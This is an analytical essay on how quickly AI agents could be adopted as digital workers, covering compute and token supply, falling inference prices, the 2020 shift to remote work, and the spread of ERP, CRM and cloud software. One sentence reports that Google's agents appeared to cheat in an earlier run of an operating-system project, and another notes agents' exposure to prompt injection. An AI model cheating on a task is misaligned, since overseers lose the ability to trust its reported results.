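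Both figures depend on the assumption that a model's token is worth the same as a person's. Epoch AI's alternative estimate is based on how many tokens a model actually uses. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Including the two earlier figures, the highest estimate is 167 times the lowest.

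Counting only output greatly lowers the estimate for Google's operating system project. Its 2.6 billion tokens equal about 200 years of work at Aschenbrenner's rate, but most were probably input. If one token in 26 was output, as in the mid-length agent requests that Epoch AI modeled, the agents wrote 100 million tokens. That equals about eight years of work at Aschenbrenner's rate, or between 12 and 125 days at GPT-5's rate.

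Google reported that its AI agents built an operating system for $917. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that simple operating systems are common undergraduate projects and that public versions are easy to find. Google did not check whether its agents had copied one. The $917 also covers only the final run. The agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so the team added safeguards and started again, and Google did not report how many attempts it made in total. Rabanser and colleagues still count the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

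Other counts of agents' tokens need the same correction. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But most of the agents' tokens are text that the models have already processed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that more than 95 percent of the input in agent work is already in the KV cache. The supplier avoids most of the arithmetic but has to keep the data in memory, so agents strain the supply of memory more than a chatbot does. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, argues that the number of tokens per unit of useful work also determines whether electricity becomes a serious bottleneck, and that this number is poorly measured.

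### The size of the digital workforce

The table applies the formula to the 3.4 million Blackwell chips, with u set at 50 percent. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses the same figure because cloud services need spare capacity for busy hours.

| Tokens for a day's work | Workers at 8,000 tokens of input | At 25,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 (Aschenbrenner) | 18 billion | 5.4 billion | 450 million |
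| 240,000 (speed of human thought) | 3.6 billion | 1.1 billion | 90 million |
| 800,000 (GPT-5, low) | 1.1 billion | 320 million | 27 million |
| 8 million (GPT-5, high) | 110 million | 32 million | 2.7 million |

The result varies by a factor of 167 with the choice of w and by a factor of 40 with the context length. Errors in N or u matter little by comparison. Long jobs tend to need both many tokens and long contexts, so the two lowest figures in the last column are the most plausible for agents that take over whole jobs. These figures give a range of about 3 million to 27 million workers.

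The calculation leaves out the other 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, but it also assumes that nobody uses Blackwell chips for research or training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. If that split is typical, these two simplifications roughly cancel out. The best commercial models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, though, so the same chips would run fewer copies of them.

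Published estimates are of a similar magnitude. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy 7 million digital workers in October 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It divided about 19 trillion tokens a day by the number of tokens in a day's work, which gave 80 million workers at the speed of human thought and 2.4 to 24 million at GPT-5's rates. A different method divides OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's and gives only about 100,000 workers.

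01.me estimated 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026, assuming that each worker generates 100 tokens per second throughout a 160-hour month. One of its methods counts only the workers that AI companies' revenue could pay for, which helps explain why the world total is no higher than Epoch AI's figure for one company. *Compute as People*, by a blogger writing as caseymilkweed, gave a higher estimate. It estimated that on tasks models can already do, an H100, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, could do as much work in half an hour as an expert does in about an hour. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could therefore do 8 million hours of work every hour. Running day and night, they would match about 34 million people working 40-hour weeks.

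The human workforce is much larger. caseymilkweed puts the number of knowledge workers at roughly 1 billion, and Barnett's growth scenarios for Epoch AI involve tens of billions of digital workers. All these estimates apply only to tasks that AI can do, and they show how much work the chips could support, not how many jobs agents can fill.

Each digital worker may require fairly little capital. Epoch AI estimates that a large site Amazon built for Anthropic cost about $35 billion and has 1.1 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, which works out to $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI ran its models on 480,000 H100-equivalents. If these supported 7 million digital workers, each would need about $3,400 of equipment and 110 watts, not much more than a firm might spend on a new employee's laptop and desk. The interval for the number of workers gives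 a range of $80 to $60,000 of equipment each. At the high end, digital labor would need about as much capital per worker as many factory jobs.

### Falling prices and growing bills

AI of a given quality is getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The rate varies widely between tests. Another study cited in *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

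A task that only the most expensive model can do may become affordable within a couple of years as inference costs fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives the example of copying the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If costs fell tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The decline could slow, because a model below a certain size may be too small to do the job.

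However, customers' bills may not fall with the price. *The Price of Progress* also found that running the best models costs 3 to 18 times more each year. Users switch to better models and give them longer tasks. If the price per token falls tenfold but a job uses ten times as many tokens, the job costs the same. Epoch AI cites reports that some software engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Over 250 working days, that would be $75,000 on top of the engineer's salary.

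Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 with an engineer and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. That makes the agent 5 to 100 times cheaper, before the cost of having someone check its work. For long office tasks done through the screen, Simular's results showed almost no savings over wages, at $56 per completed task. If costs fell fivefold a year, that would drop to about $11 after one year. The price of tokens therefore looks like a temporary obstacle for most office work, as long as customers can buy as many tokens as they want at the going rate.

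### Shortages and spending in 2026

In 2026, the supply of computing power for AI often fell short of demand. Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to generate them was growing about 3.4-fold. Programmers alone could use up the available capacity for long contexts. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and about 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If all the daily users worked with it as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips could supply 500 million per second at the longest context.

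The estimate of demand is rough, since growth in tokens may come largely from small, cheap models, but there are other signs that computing power is scarce. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. The newsletter FutureParty reported in April that rental prices for Blackwell chips had nearly doubled and that OpenAI had dropped its video product Sora to free up computing power.

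Suppliers have responded by spending more. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Xinhua reported in November that the quarterly revenue of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Much of the money is borrowed. Reuters reported the same month that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England had warned that AI borrowing was adding to the risks in the financial system.

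Memory is scarce too. Android Authority reported in December that AI now takes up about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, which expects shipments of personal computers to fall about 14 percent in 2026 as prices rise. Buyers can adopt digital labor without new capital only if they already have working computers, and AI suppliers' demand for memory is making those computers more expensive to replace.

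A shortage of power can delay a data center for years. OpenAI's data centers used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its site in Abilene, Texas, might eventually have 20 buildings, but while the first eight were under construction, The Information reported that the grid could supply only those eight for the time being. Developers can look for sites with spare power elsewhere, as OpenAI has done in Wisconsin and Michigan. They can also rent more of the computing power that already exists. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI computing power is held by smaller developers and other users, and OpenAI and Anthropic could take over more of it.

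Better algorithms could also ease the shortage. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. If better models don't have to be much larger, agents can improve without each one needing many more chips.

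But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so developers' own researchers compete with customers for it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. This growth can't last long, since a year of it would multiply their use by about 4,000. But for now, a developer may well earn more in the long run by giving scarce chips to its researchers than by renting them to a customer's accounts department.

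### How long supply could hold agents back

If a true drop-in remote worker had appeared at the end of 2025, and the Blackwell chips could have run between 2.7 million and 27 million of them, these agents would have equaled at most about 3 percent of the world's knowledge workers. Firms would have bid against each other for the agents, raising the price toward the wages of the people the agents could replace. Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom" would have been fairly limited in the first year, no matter how easy the agents were to onboard.

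But capacity grows over time. If it grows by a factor of g each year, going from W workers to M takes ln(M/W) / ln(g) years. With g at 3.4, the 27 million workers would become a billion around the end of 2028, and the 2.7 million would do so in late 2030. Capacity for 50 million workers would arrive between mid-2026 and mid-2028. A tenfold error in tokens per worker makes a large difference to the table but shifts each of these dates by only 1.9 years.

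Recent growth has been somewhat faster than 3.4-fold. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), found that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold. Part of the difference is probably due to memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data, which limits how fast models can write when contexts are long. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips is growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. More efficient models would shorten the wait further, but multiplying the fall in prices by the growth in capacity would count the effect of better chips twice.

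The dates depend much more on whether capacity keeps growing this fast. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year because lenders lost confidence or the grid could not keep up, reaching a billion AI workers would take 9 to 15 years instead of 3 to 5. That delay would be similar to those of earlier technologies, and it would come from the need for capital, which digital labor is supposed to avoid.

In late 2026, the supply of computing power is a fairly minor constraint on using agents for ordinary office work. Computing power is scarcest for long-context coding with the largest models, where customers will pay the most. If its price doubled, having an agent enter an invoice through a program's on-screen interface would cost about $2 instead of $1. Some firms would then go back to entering invoices by hand, but most firms that don't use such an agent today have reasons other than a shortage of chips.

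## The move to remote work in 2020 as a precedent

Firms usually take years to change how they work, but in the spring of 2020 American firms moved much of their office work into employees' homes within weeks. The move required little new equipment. Like digital labor, it depended mainly on software, internet connections and managers' permission, so it gives some idea of how fast work can change once the equipment is in place.

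### How large the shift was

| Date | Full paid US workdays worked at home | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.4% | Time diaries |
| 1975 | 0.6% | Time diaries |
| 1995 | 2.2% | Time diaries |
| 2005 | 3.4% | Time diaries |
| 2019 | 7.2% | Time diaries |
| May 2020 | 61.5% | Online survey |
| June 2023 | 28% | Online survey |
| July 2026 | 26% | Online survey |

Barrero and colleagues took the figures up to 2019 from studies in which people record everything they did on one day. A day counts as worked from home if the person did at least six hours of paid work at home. The later figures come from the economists' own monthly survey, which now asks where people worked on each day of the previous week. In May 2020 it asked only whether they were currently working from home, working on business premises or not working, and the 61.5 percent excludes people who were not working.

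The peak of 61.5 percent probably overstates how much work moved home. Dingel and Neiman estimated that 37 percent of jobs could be done from home. If everyone in those jobs had worked from home, and nobody else had, the share could have reached 61.5 percent only if about 40 in every 100 workers had stopped working, which is far more than did. Either the survey overstated home working, or many people did parts of an on-site job from home. HR Brew (2023) reported on research suggesting that the official count, by contrast, was up to 25 percentage points too low in the first year, because the government asked whether people had worked from home "because of the coronavirus pandemic."

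Economists also disagree about the present level of remote work. In *How Much Work from Home Is There in the United States?* (2024), Barrero, Bloom and colleagues compared several surveys and found that people worked from home for 29 percent of full workdays in two online surveys, 23 percent of work hours in the time diaries and 14 percent of hours in the government's main employment survey. In *Measuring Work from Home* (2025), Buckman, Barrero and colleagues found that the differences shrink greatly when the surveys cover the same people and ask about the same thing. They prefer an estimate of a quarter of workdays. Decker, in *How Many People Work From Home?* (2026), argues for about 20 percent because people who answer online surveys are unusually likely to work online. The data from those surveys imply, for example, that a fifth of workers in restaurants and hotels work from home, which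 is hard to believe.

Even on Decker's view, the lasting increase was large. In the time diaries, which don't depend on online respondents, home working nearly tripled, from 7.2 percent of workdays in 2019 to 19.8 percent.

### A long lag that ended in weeks

Video meetings, shared online files and workplace chat were available well before the pandemic. The share of American adults with broadband at home rose from zero in 2000 to more than 70 percent in 2018. Yet home working only doubled between 2005 and 2019, growing by about 5.5 percent a year. At that rate, it would have reached 26 percent of workdays in about 2043. Barrero and colleagues estimate that the pandemic jump in home working equaled almost 40 years of earlier growth.

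By 2019 most of the physical obstacles to remote work were gone, but owning computers had not been enough to make firms change quickly.

Barrero and colleagues think a lack of information was a large part of the reason. A firm couldn't know how well remote work would go until it tried, and a firm that tried it alone learned little about what would happen if its customers and suppliers also worked from home. In surveys of tens of thousands of people, most American workers said they had been more productive at home than they expected. Employers later planned more home days for the workers who had been most pleasantly surprised. People may misjudge their own productivity, but these answers help explain why many firms kept remote work after they were free to drop it.

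Emanuel and Harrington (2023), in *Working Remotely?*, studied the call centers of a Fortune 500 company. Before the pandemic, the company employed both remote and on-site staff in the same jobs, and its phone system routed calls to them at random. The remote workers answered 12 percent fewer calls an hour. When the offices closed and everyone worked remotely, the formerly on-site workers' rate fell by 4 percent relative to that of colleagues who were already at home, leaving a gap of 8 percent. About two thirds of the original gap therefore came from who had chosen the remote jobs, not from working at home.

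The company promoted remote staff less than half as often as on-site staff, which gave ambitious workers a reason to avoid remote jobs. Emanuel and Harrington describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which call-center firms would all have gained from offering remote jobs on the same terms as on-site ones, but a firm that did so alone risked attracting the less productive applicants. They estimate from a model that this fear reduced remote employment by 22 percent. AI agents don't choose their employers, so this cause of delay has no obvious counterpart in digital labor. The slow spread of remote work before 2020 may therefore make the outlook for agents seem worse than it is.

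At the same company, the lag ended abruptly. Before the closures, 229 of its on-site workers had obtained permission to work remotely. On March 15, 2020, the company let all its on-site workers work from home, and on April 6 it closed the call centers. In those three weeks, another 1,592 people, about seven times the number previously approved, took their headsets and computers home and went on answering the same kinds of calls.

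Managers everywhere could skip the usual approvals for remote work because the alternative was often to stop work. Clients were at home too, so a firm didn't have to persuade them to accept a video call. A firm that had gone remote in 2018 would have had to justify it to everyone it dealt with.

### What was lost

Working from home made the calls slightly worse. Customers of workers who had gone remote spent 11 percent longer on hold and were 3 percent more likely to call back within two days, which often means the first answer was incomplete. Less experienced workers accounted for most of the decline, probably because they could no longer turn to a colleague for quick advice. Remote workers also had fewer training sessions and individual meetings with their managers. Customers' satisfaction scores didn't change detectably, but only 11 percent of customers left a rating, and the average was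 4.8 out of 5.

Software engineering suffered in a similar way. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) found that software engineers received 18.3 percent more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that the quality of the code improved. Much of the help that coworkers give each other is informal, and firms noticed its absence only after they had separated the people involved. They could easily overlook it again when they replace some of those people with agents.

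The call-center company still quadrupled the share of its phone staff who worked remotely. Emanuel and Harrington (2024) calculate that savings on office rent and staff turnover could outweigh the lower productivity of people working at home, though not the cost of attracting less productive workers. Firms evidently accept somewhat worse service if it is cheap enough. An agent may therefore be worth using even if it performs worse than an experienced employee, provided its mistakes do no more harm than a longer wait on the phone.

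### How well the comparison fits AI workers

The shift left firms better prepared for agents. Colleagues who once talked across a desk now write in chat channels and keep their files online, where an agent with the right permissions can read them. These habits have continued even where people have returned to the office. In a September 2026 survey of 1,835 college-educated workers, Emanuel and Harrington (2026, *Remote Work from the Office*) found that people spent about half of their office days entirely on video calls or working alone. On 71 percent of office days, at least one teammate was somewhere else, and 37 percent of respondents had attended a virtual meeting with everyone in the same office.

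An agent could take part in much of this work without the firm changing how its people communicate, which Aschenbrenner's argument requires. But an agent can't consult a video call later unless somebody records it.

The analogy is weaker because in 2020 only the location of the work changed. The call-center workers already knew the company's products and procedures, and their managers knew whom they could rely on. A firm that hands a job to an agent changes who does the work. Even if every file is already online, the firm has to decide, as it did not in 2020, whether to give the agent access to customer accounts and who is responsible if the agent misuses them.

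Firms also had no choice in 2020. The alternative to remote work was no work, so even a poor version was good enough to start with. A firm considering an agent usually compares it with an employee who is already doing the job, and it can wait a year to see how its competitors fare. Competitors that cut costs with agents might eventually force it to adopt them too, but that pressure would be spread over several years and would be much stronger in some industries than in others.

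Once firms could choose again, they reversed much of the change. Home working gained 54 percentage points between 2019 and May 2020, but only about a third of that gain remained in July 2026, though the unusual way of counting in 2020 exaggerates the drop. Return-to-office policies are still having some effect. Emily Davis (2026) reported in *Return-to-Office Gained New Momentum in First Half of 2026* that American office visits rose 6 percent between January and June. If firms adopt agents suddenly, they could likewise cut back as they find out which jobs the agents do badly.

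Steven Davis, one of the economists who run the monthly survey, attributes the 2020 shift to "an unusual combination of shock and circumstances" in *Work from home, AI, and the labor market* (2024), and thinks it would otherwise have taken decades. He expects AI to spread more slowly, as steam power and electricity did, partly because firms fear lawsuits. For example, a bank might predict loan defaults better with AI but still face a costly discrimination case. Davis wrote in July 2024, before agents could do much, and some of his other reasons, such as the need to collect data for each new application, apply less to general-purpose models. His point about the shock still holds, since nothing comparable is forcing firms to adopt agents all at once.

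### Remote hiring and later AI hiring

The pandemic may have made AI spread faster by changing firms. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) tests this with a database of nearly all online job postings in the United States. It measures the share of each firm's full-time postings that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and the first nine months of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It then measures the share that mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024.

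A simple comparison would be misleading, because firms that like new technology may adopt both, and because the tasks people can do at home are often tasks that AI can help with. Schubert therefore uses an instrumental variable, a factor that pushed some firms toward remote work but should have had no other effect on their use of AI. The factor is the pressure to match what other employers were offering:

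Z = L × T

T is the extent to which a firm's own jobs could be done remotely, and L is the same measure for all employers in the cities where it hires. Both date from 2019, and Z is their product. If two firms each have T = 0.6, but L is 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second, Z is 0.30 for the first and 0.18 for the second. The first firm's Z is higher because more of its competitors for staff can offer remote jobs. For a restaurant chain with T = 0.05, the same difference in L changes Z by only 0.01. Schubert controls for T and L separately, so the estimate relies only on their product.

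When this pressure led a firm to offer 10 percentage points more remote jobs, the share of its postings mentioning generative AI was later 0.4 percentage points higher. Schubert also compared occupations within the same firm and found that 10 points more remote hiring raised the AI share by 0.7 points. This second comparison rules out the explanation that some firms are just keener on technology.

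These effects are only 4 to 7 postings per thousand, but they are large relative to the average. Only about 1 in a thousand of a typical firm's postings mentioned generative AI, and 96 percent of firms never mentioned it. The results were similar when Schubert excluded San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle, or used long commutes as the source of pressure. Excluding the technology industry halved the effect across firms but barely changed the effect within firms. The pressure also did not predict which firms had been increasing their AI hiring before the pandemic, as we would expect if it doesn't just identify innovative firms.

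Schubert's explanation is an "organizational technology ladder," in which adopting one technology makes the next one cheaper. In his model, the cost of adopting generative AI is

C = S_G − ω × (S₀ + S_R)

S_G is the technical capability that generative AI requires, S₀ is the capability the firm had before the pandemic, S_R is the capability it added for remote work, and ω is the fraction of S_R it can reuse. Remote work therefore lowers the cost by ω × S_R. The hiring data fit this account. Firms that moved toward remote work advertised more jobs requiring skills in data management, machine learning and management, and firms already strong in such skills were more likely to put a potential use of AI into practice. Of the earnings calls that showed a firm had adopted generative AI, 44 percent mentioned existing data systems as a help and 29 percent mentioned cloud systems.

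Each point of remote hiring had more than twice the effect on AI hiring at firms with return-to-office mandates as at firms without them. Schubert suggests that the firms with mandates found dispersed teams hard to coordinate and turned to automation to avoid the problem. He treats this result as suggestive. Any firm missing from the list of mandates was counted as not having one, so the comparison may partly be between well-known companies and lesser-known ones.

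If the move to remote work prepared firms for agents, the cost of integrating agents will vary widely between firms. Companies that rebuilt their systems for remote work could adopt agents fairly quickly, while those that never did would have to do that work first. Remote jobs might also be the first that AI replaces. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You*, an earlier version of the study it describes found that remote postings fell by about 19 percent after ChatGPT's release at firms with many jobs exposed to AI, and hardly changed at other firms. But technology companies were also cutting back on hiring then, so AI may not have caused most of that fall.

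Job postings are a limited measure of AI use. They show what a firm formally asks for, so they miss employees who start using a chatbot on their own. Schubert's data also end in September 2024, when few firms had agents to deploy. Even a posting that lists AI skills is an attempt to hire a person. A firm that gave a vacant job to an agent would have no reason to advertise it, so this method could miss drop-in remote workers entirely.

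## How long business software and cloud computing took to spread

The pandemic left firms little choice about remote work, but they could take their time adopting business software. The history of that software is therefore a better guide to how fast firms change without such pressure. It is also the reference class (a set of past cases used to predict a new one) that is hardest to reconcile with the expectation that digital labor will spread quickly. Much of this software ran on computers that firms already owned, yet it took well over a decade to reach half of firms, and some of it still hasn't reached that share.

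Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems keep a company's purchasing, stock, accounts and staff records in one place. Customer relationship management (CRM) programs record a company's customers and its dealings with them. Cloud computing means renting software, storage or computing power over the internet. The ERP systems of the 1990s often required new servers. Salesforce, an online CRM program, needed only a web browser and a subscription, so it is more like a rented software agent than those ERP systems were.

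### Adoption since the 1990s

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten staff in most industries outside farming and finance. In the table, small firms have 10 to 49 staff and large firms have 250 or more.

| Product and early milestone | What counts as use | All firms | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERP (SAP's R/3, 1992) | Using an ERP program | 37.9% in 2021, 43.3% in 2023 | 41% | 89% |
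| CRM (Salesforce, 1999) | Using a CRM program | 25.8% in 2023 | 25% | 65% |
| Cloud (Amazon Web Services, 2006) | Paying for any cloud service | 17.8% in 2014, 45.3% in 2023, 52.7% in 2025 | 52% (10 to 249 staff) | 85% |

The ERP and CRM figures come from Eurostat's *E-business integration* (2024) and *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025* (2026). The cloud figures come from Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) and from EUbusiness, a news site that relays Eurostat's releases.

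In Sweden, 30 percent of firms used ERP software in 2009 and 43 percent in 2014, according to DBnomics' *Share of enterprises that use ERP software by industrial classification*. Eurostat puts the share at 58.6 percent in 2023. Large firms automated much earlier than small ones. By January 2010, 72 percent of large EU firms and 37 percent of small ones shared information automatically between departments, through ERP or other means, according to Eurostat.

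Some of these low numbers reflect a lack of demand. Trading Economics' *Enterprises Using Software Solutions, Like CRM To Analyse Information About Clients* is a narrower series that counts only firms that analyze customer data for marketing. Their share rose from 17.0 percent in 2009 to 21.1 percent in 2017, then fell to 19.5 percent in 2021. So small a change in twelve years suggests that most other firms didn't want the software. Very small firms may have little use for ERP either. In the United Kingdom, only 4.4 percent of firms with fewer than ten staff had it in 2019, according to DBnomics. Agents can do many kinds of office work, so they should appeal to more firms than ERP does.

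A firm counts as a cloud user even if it rents only email. In 2025, 85 percent of cloud customers used the cloud for email and 28 percent used it for CRM, EUbusiness reports. That means about 45 percent of all firms used cloud email and 15 percent used cloud CRM, a quarter of a century after Salesforce began. Both need the same computers and internet connection, but every firm needs email, and moving it to the cloud hardly changes anyone's work.

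### Co-invention

A CRM program comes without customer data, and the buyer has to decide which customers to record, who updates the entries, and what the sales staff should do differently. Economists call this work co-invention, an idea that Timothy Bresnahan, Shane Greenstein and others developed in the 1990s. Bresnahan and Yin write in *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today* that information technologies "permit, but do not direct" the invention of uses. A supplier can sell the same program to a thousand firms, but each firm still has to work out how to use it.

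In Bresnahan and Yin's example of billing, computers replaced clerks who looked up balances in a paper register and wrote out bills. These clerks were few and comparatively cheap to employ, so the savings were modest. The greater value came later, when managers used the billing records to make better decisions and improve the service. Banks likewise installed cash machines that worked outside opening hours, then linked them so that customers could withdraw money in other cities. Each improvement built on what the firm had learned from a simpler version, and such experimentation can continue for decades.

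Bresnahan and Yin examined the arrival of mobile devices, cloud computing and large-scale data analysis in firms, and found that better technology had not sped up co-invention, which still took as much thought and experiment as it had over the previous fifty years. It had arguably become harder, because newer systems often involve suppliers and customers as well as the firm. However, their evidence predates large language models. In a January 2016 survey they cite, only 6 percent of respondents called AI a top trend.

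### What an agent changes

A drop-in remote worker would need less co-invention than an ERP system because a firm could give it an existing job, such as a billing clerk's, without redesigning the work. Agents might also replace more people than billing software did, and better-paid ones, which would make simple substitution much more valuable. Redesigning the work would still take experiments. An agent can suggest and draft a new complaints procedure, but the firm has to try it for a few months to learn how customers react.

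Data migration would be much less of a problem for software agents. To install an ERP system, a firm has to move years of records out of older programs, where one supplier may appear under three names. An agent that works in the existing programs leaves the records where they are, but somebody still has to tell it which of the three names is current.

Agents also require less staff training. A new ERP system changes the daily routine of everyone who orders goods or enters invoices, while an agent mainly affects the people who assign and check its work. They need some time to learn where it tends to go wrong, but they are a much smaller group.

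Existing contracts slow the spread of new business software because firms seldom want to pay for a replacement while the old contract has years to run. If contracts last four years and expire at an even rate, the average firm waits two years to switch. A firm can start using a software agent at once if the agent works with its existing software. Firms that have outsourced the work itself still face the delay. For example, a retailer that uses an outside call center may have to wait for that contract to end before it can give the calls to software agents.

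Security review is the one cause of delay that agents could make worse. Unlike a CRM program, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, so reviewers have more to check. They can skip part of the review if the company buys the agent from an existing supplier.

### Agents that do the integration themselves

People who expect fast diffusion can reasonably argue that agents could do much of their own installation, which ERP software could not. An agent that can program could write the code that links a firm's systems, convert the old records and test the result. If so, the slow pace of co-invention over the past fifty years may not be a good predictor of its pace over the next ten.

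The evidence for this reply is so far mostly indirect. GPT-5.5 used code and APIs heavily in the OSWorld 2.0 tests, which shows some of the skills that integration requires. But scores on AutomationBench are little more than half, so people would still have a lot to do. Microsoft's decision to place thousands of specialists inside customers' firms also counts against the reply, because the company sells coding agents and would presumably have relied on them more if they could do the whole job.

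The time saved also depends on how much of a project is technical. Suppose writing code and converting data take up 40 percent of an 18-month integration project. If agents do this part ten times as fast, the project still takes about 11.5 months (18 × (0.6 + 0.04)). If they also halve the time needed for everything else, it takes about six. Agents could therefore shorten projects a great deal, but mostly by helping with decisions, approvals and testing, where there is less reason to expect a tenfold gain.

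Firms also report a mix of obstacles. The National Statistical Institute's *ICT usage and e-commerce in enterprises*, a 2025 survey of Bulgarian firms, asked what kept them from using AI. Of the firms that answered, 72.7 percent lacked expertise, 55.7 percent thought the costs too high, 51.8 percent had incompatible equipment or software, and 50.3 percent were unsure of the legal consequences. An agent that could set itself up would help with expertise and compatibility but would do little about legal uncertainty.

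### How many firms use AI

Esposito and Zhang report that 24 percent of American firms with employees were using AI by October 2026, and U.S. Census Bureau figures agree. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 17 to 20 percent for December 2025 to early May 2026. The Bureau's later results, tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, are 24.6 percent for the two weeks to October 4 and 25.0 percent for the two weeks to November 1.

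The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its survey question about AI use twice. It first asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and 3.8 percent of firms did in the early results (U.S. Census Bureau, *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*, 2023). In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function. The share was 10 percent in October under the old wording and 17 percent in November under the new one, and most of that jump must be due to the wording. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in October 2026. The share hardly changed with the new term, and was 24.2 percent in the first survey that used it.

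Large firms also lead in AI use, but by less than they do with ERP. In Willison's averages from the October release, 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four. The share was slightly lower, at 21.1 percent, among firms with five to nine employees. A three-person firm can evidently start using AI without much preparation, which is rarely true of ERP.

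AI adoption also looks lower when measured by the share of firms than by the share of workers. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when larger employers count for more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18 percent with a survey in which about 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs.

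Executives report even more use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. About nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity, so most of this use must be fairly light.

### Starting the clock

Esposito and Zhang's comparison from each technology's first usable product also covers electricity and firms' use of AI.

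| Technology | First usable product | Use at work seven or eight years later |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, 1896 | Motors supplied a tenth of factory power |
| Personal computer | Apple II and two rivals, 1977 | 25% of workers used a computer |
| Internet | Commercial internet, 1995 | 42% of workers used it |
| AI | GPT-2, 2019 | 45% of workers used generative AI, 24% of firms used AI |

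AI's adoption rate looks much less impressive among firms than among workers. The rate among firms is close to the computer's 25 percent, but the two aren't directly comparable because the computer figure counts workers.

Any starting date for AI is hard to defend. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph, but few firms had any use for it in 2019. Starting with ChatGPT in November 2022 cuts the time AI took to reach 24 percent of firms from almost eight years to just under four, but it leaves out years when firms already used older kinds of AI, which the Census question counts. Esposito and Zhang date the breakthrough behind today's AI to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By that date, AI took about 14 years to reach the same share of firms.

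Whether AI has spread faster than cloud computing depends on the starting date chosen for AI. In Eurostat's survey, which covers the same kinds and sizes of firms for both technologies, 17.8 percent of firms used cloud computing in 2014, eight years after Amazon launched its service. AI use reached 20 percent in 2025, up from 13 percent a year earlier. Counted from ChatGPT, that took less than three years, much faster than the cloud. Counted from GPT-2, it took six years, which is slightly faster, and counted from AlexNet, it took about 13 years, which is slower.

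A growth rate avoids the problem because it needs no starting date. In the infection model of diffusion, if the share of adopters goes from A₁ to A₂ in t years, the rate at which word spreads is

k = ln[A₂(1 − A₁) / (A₁(1 − A₂))] / t

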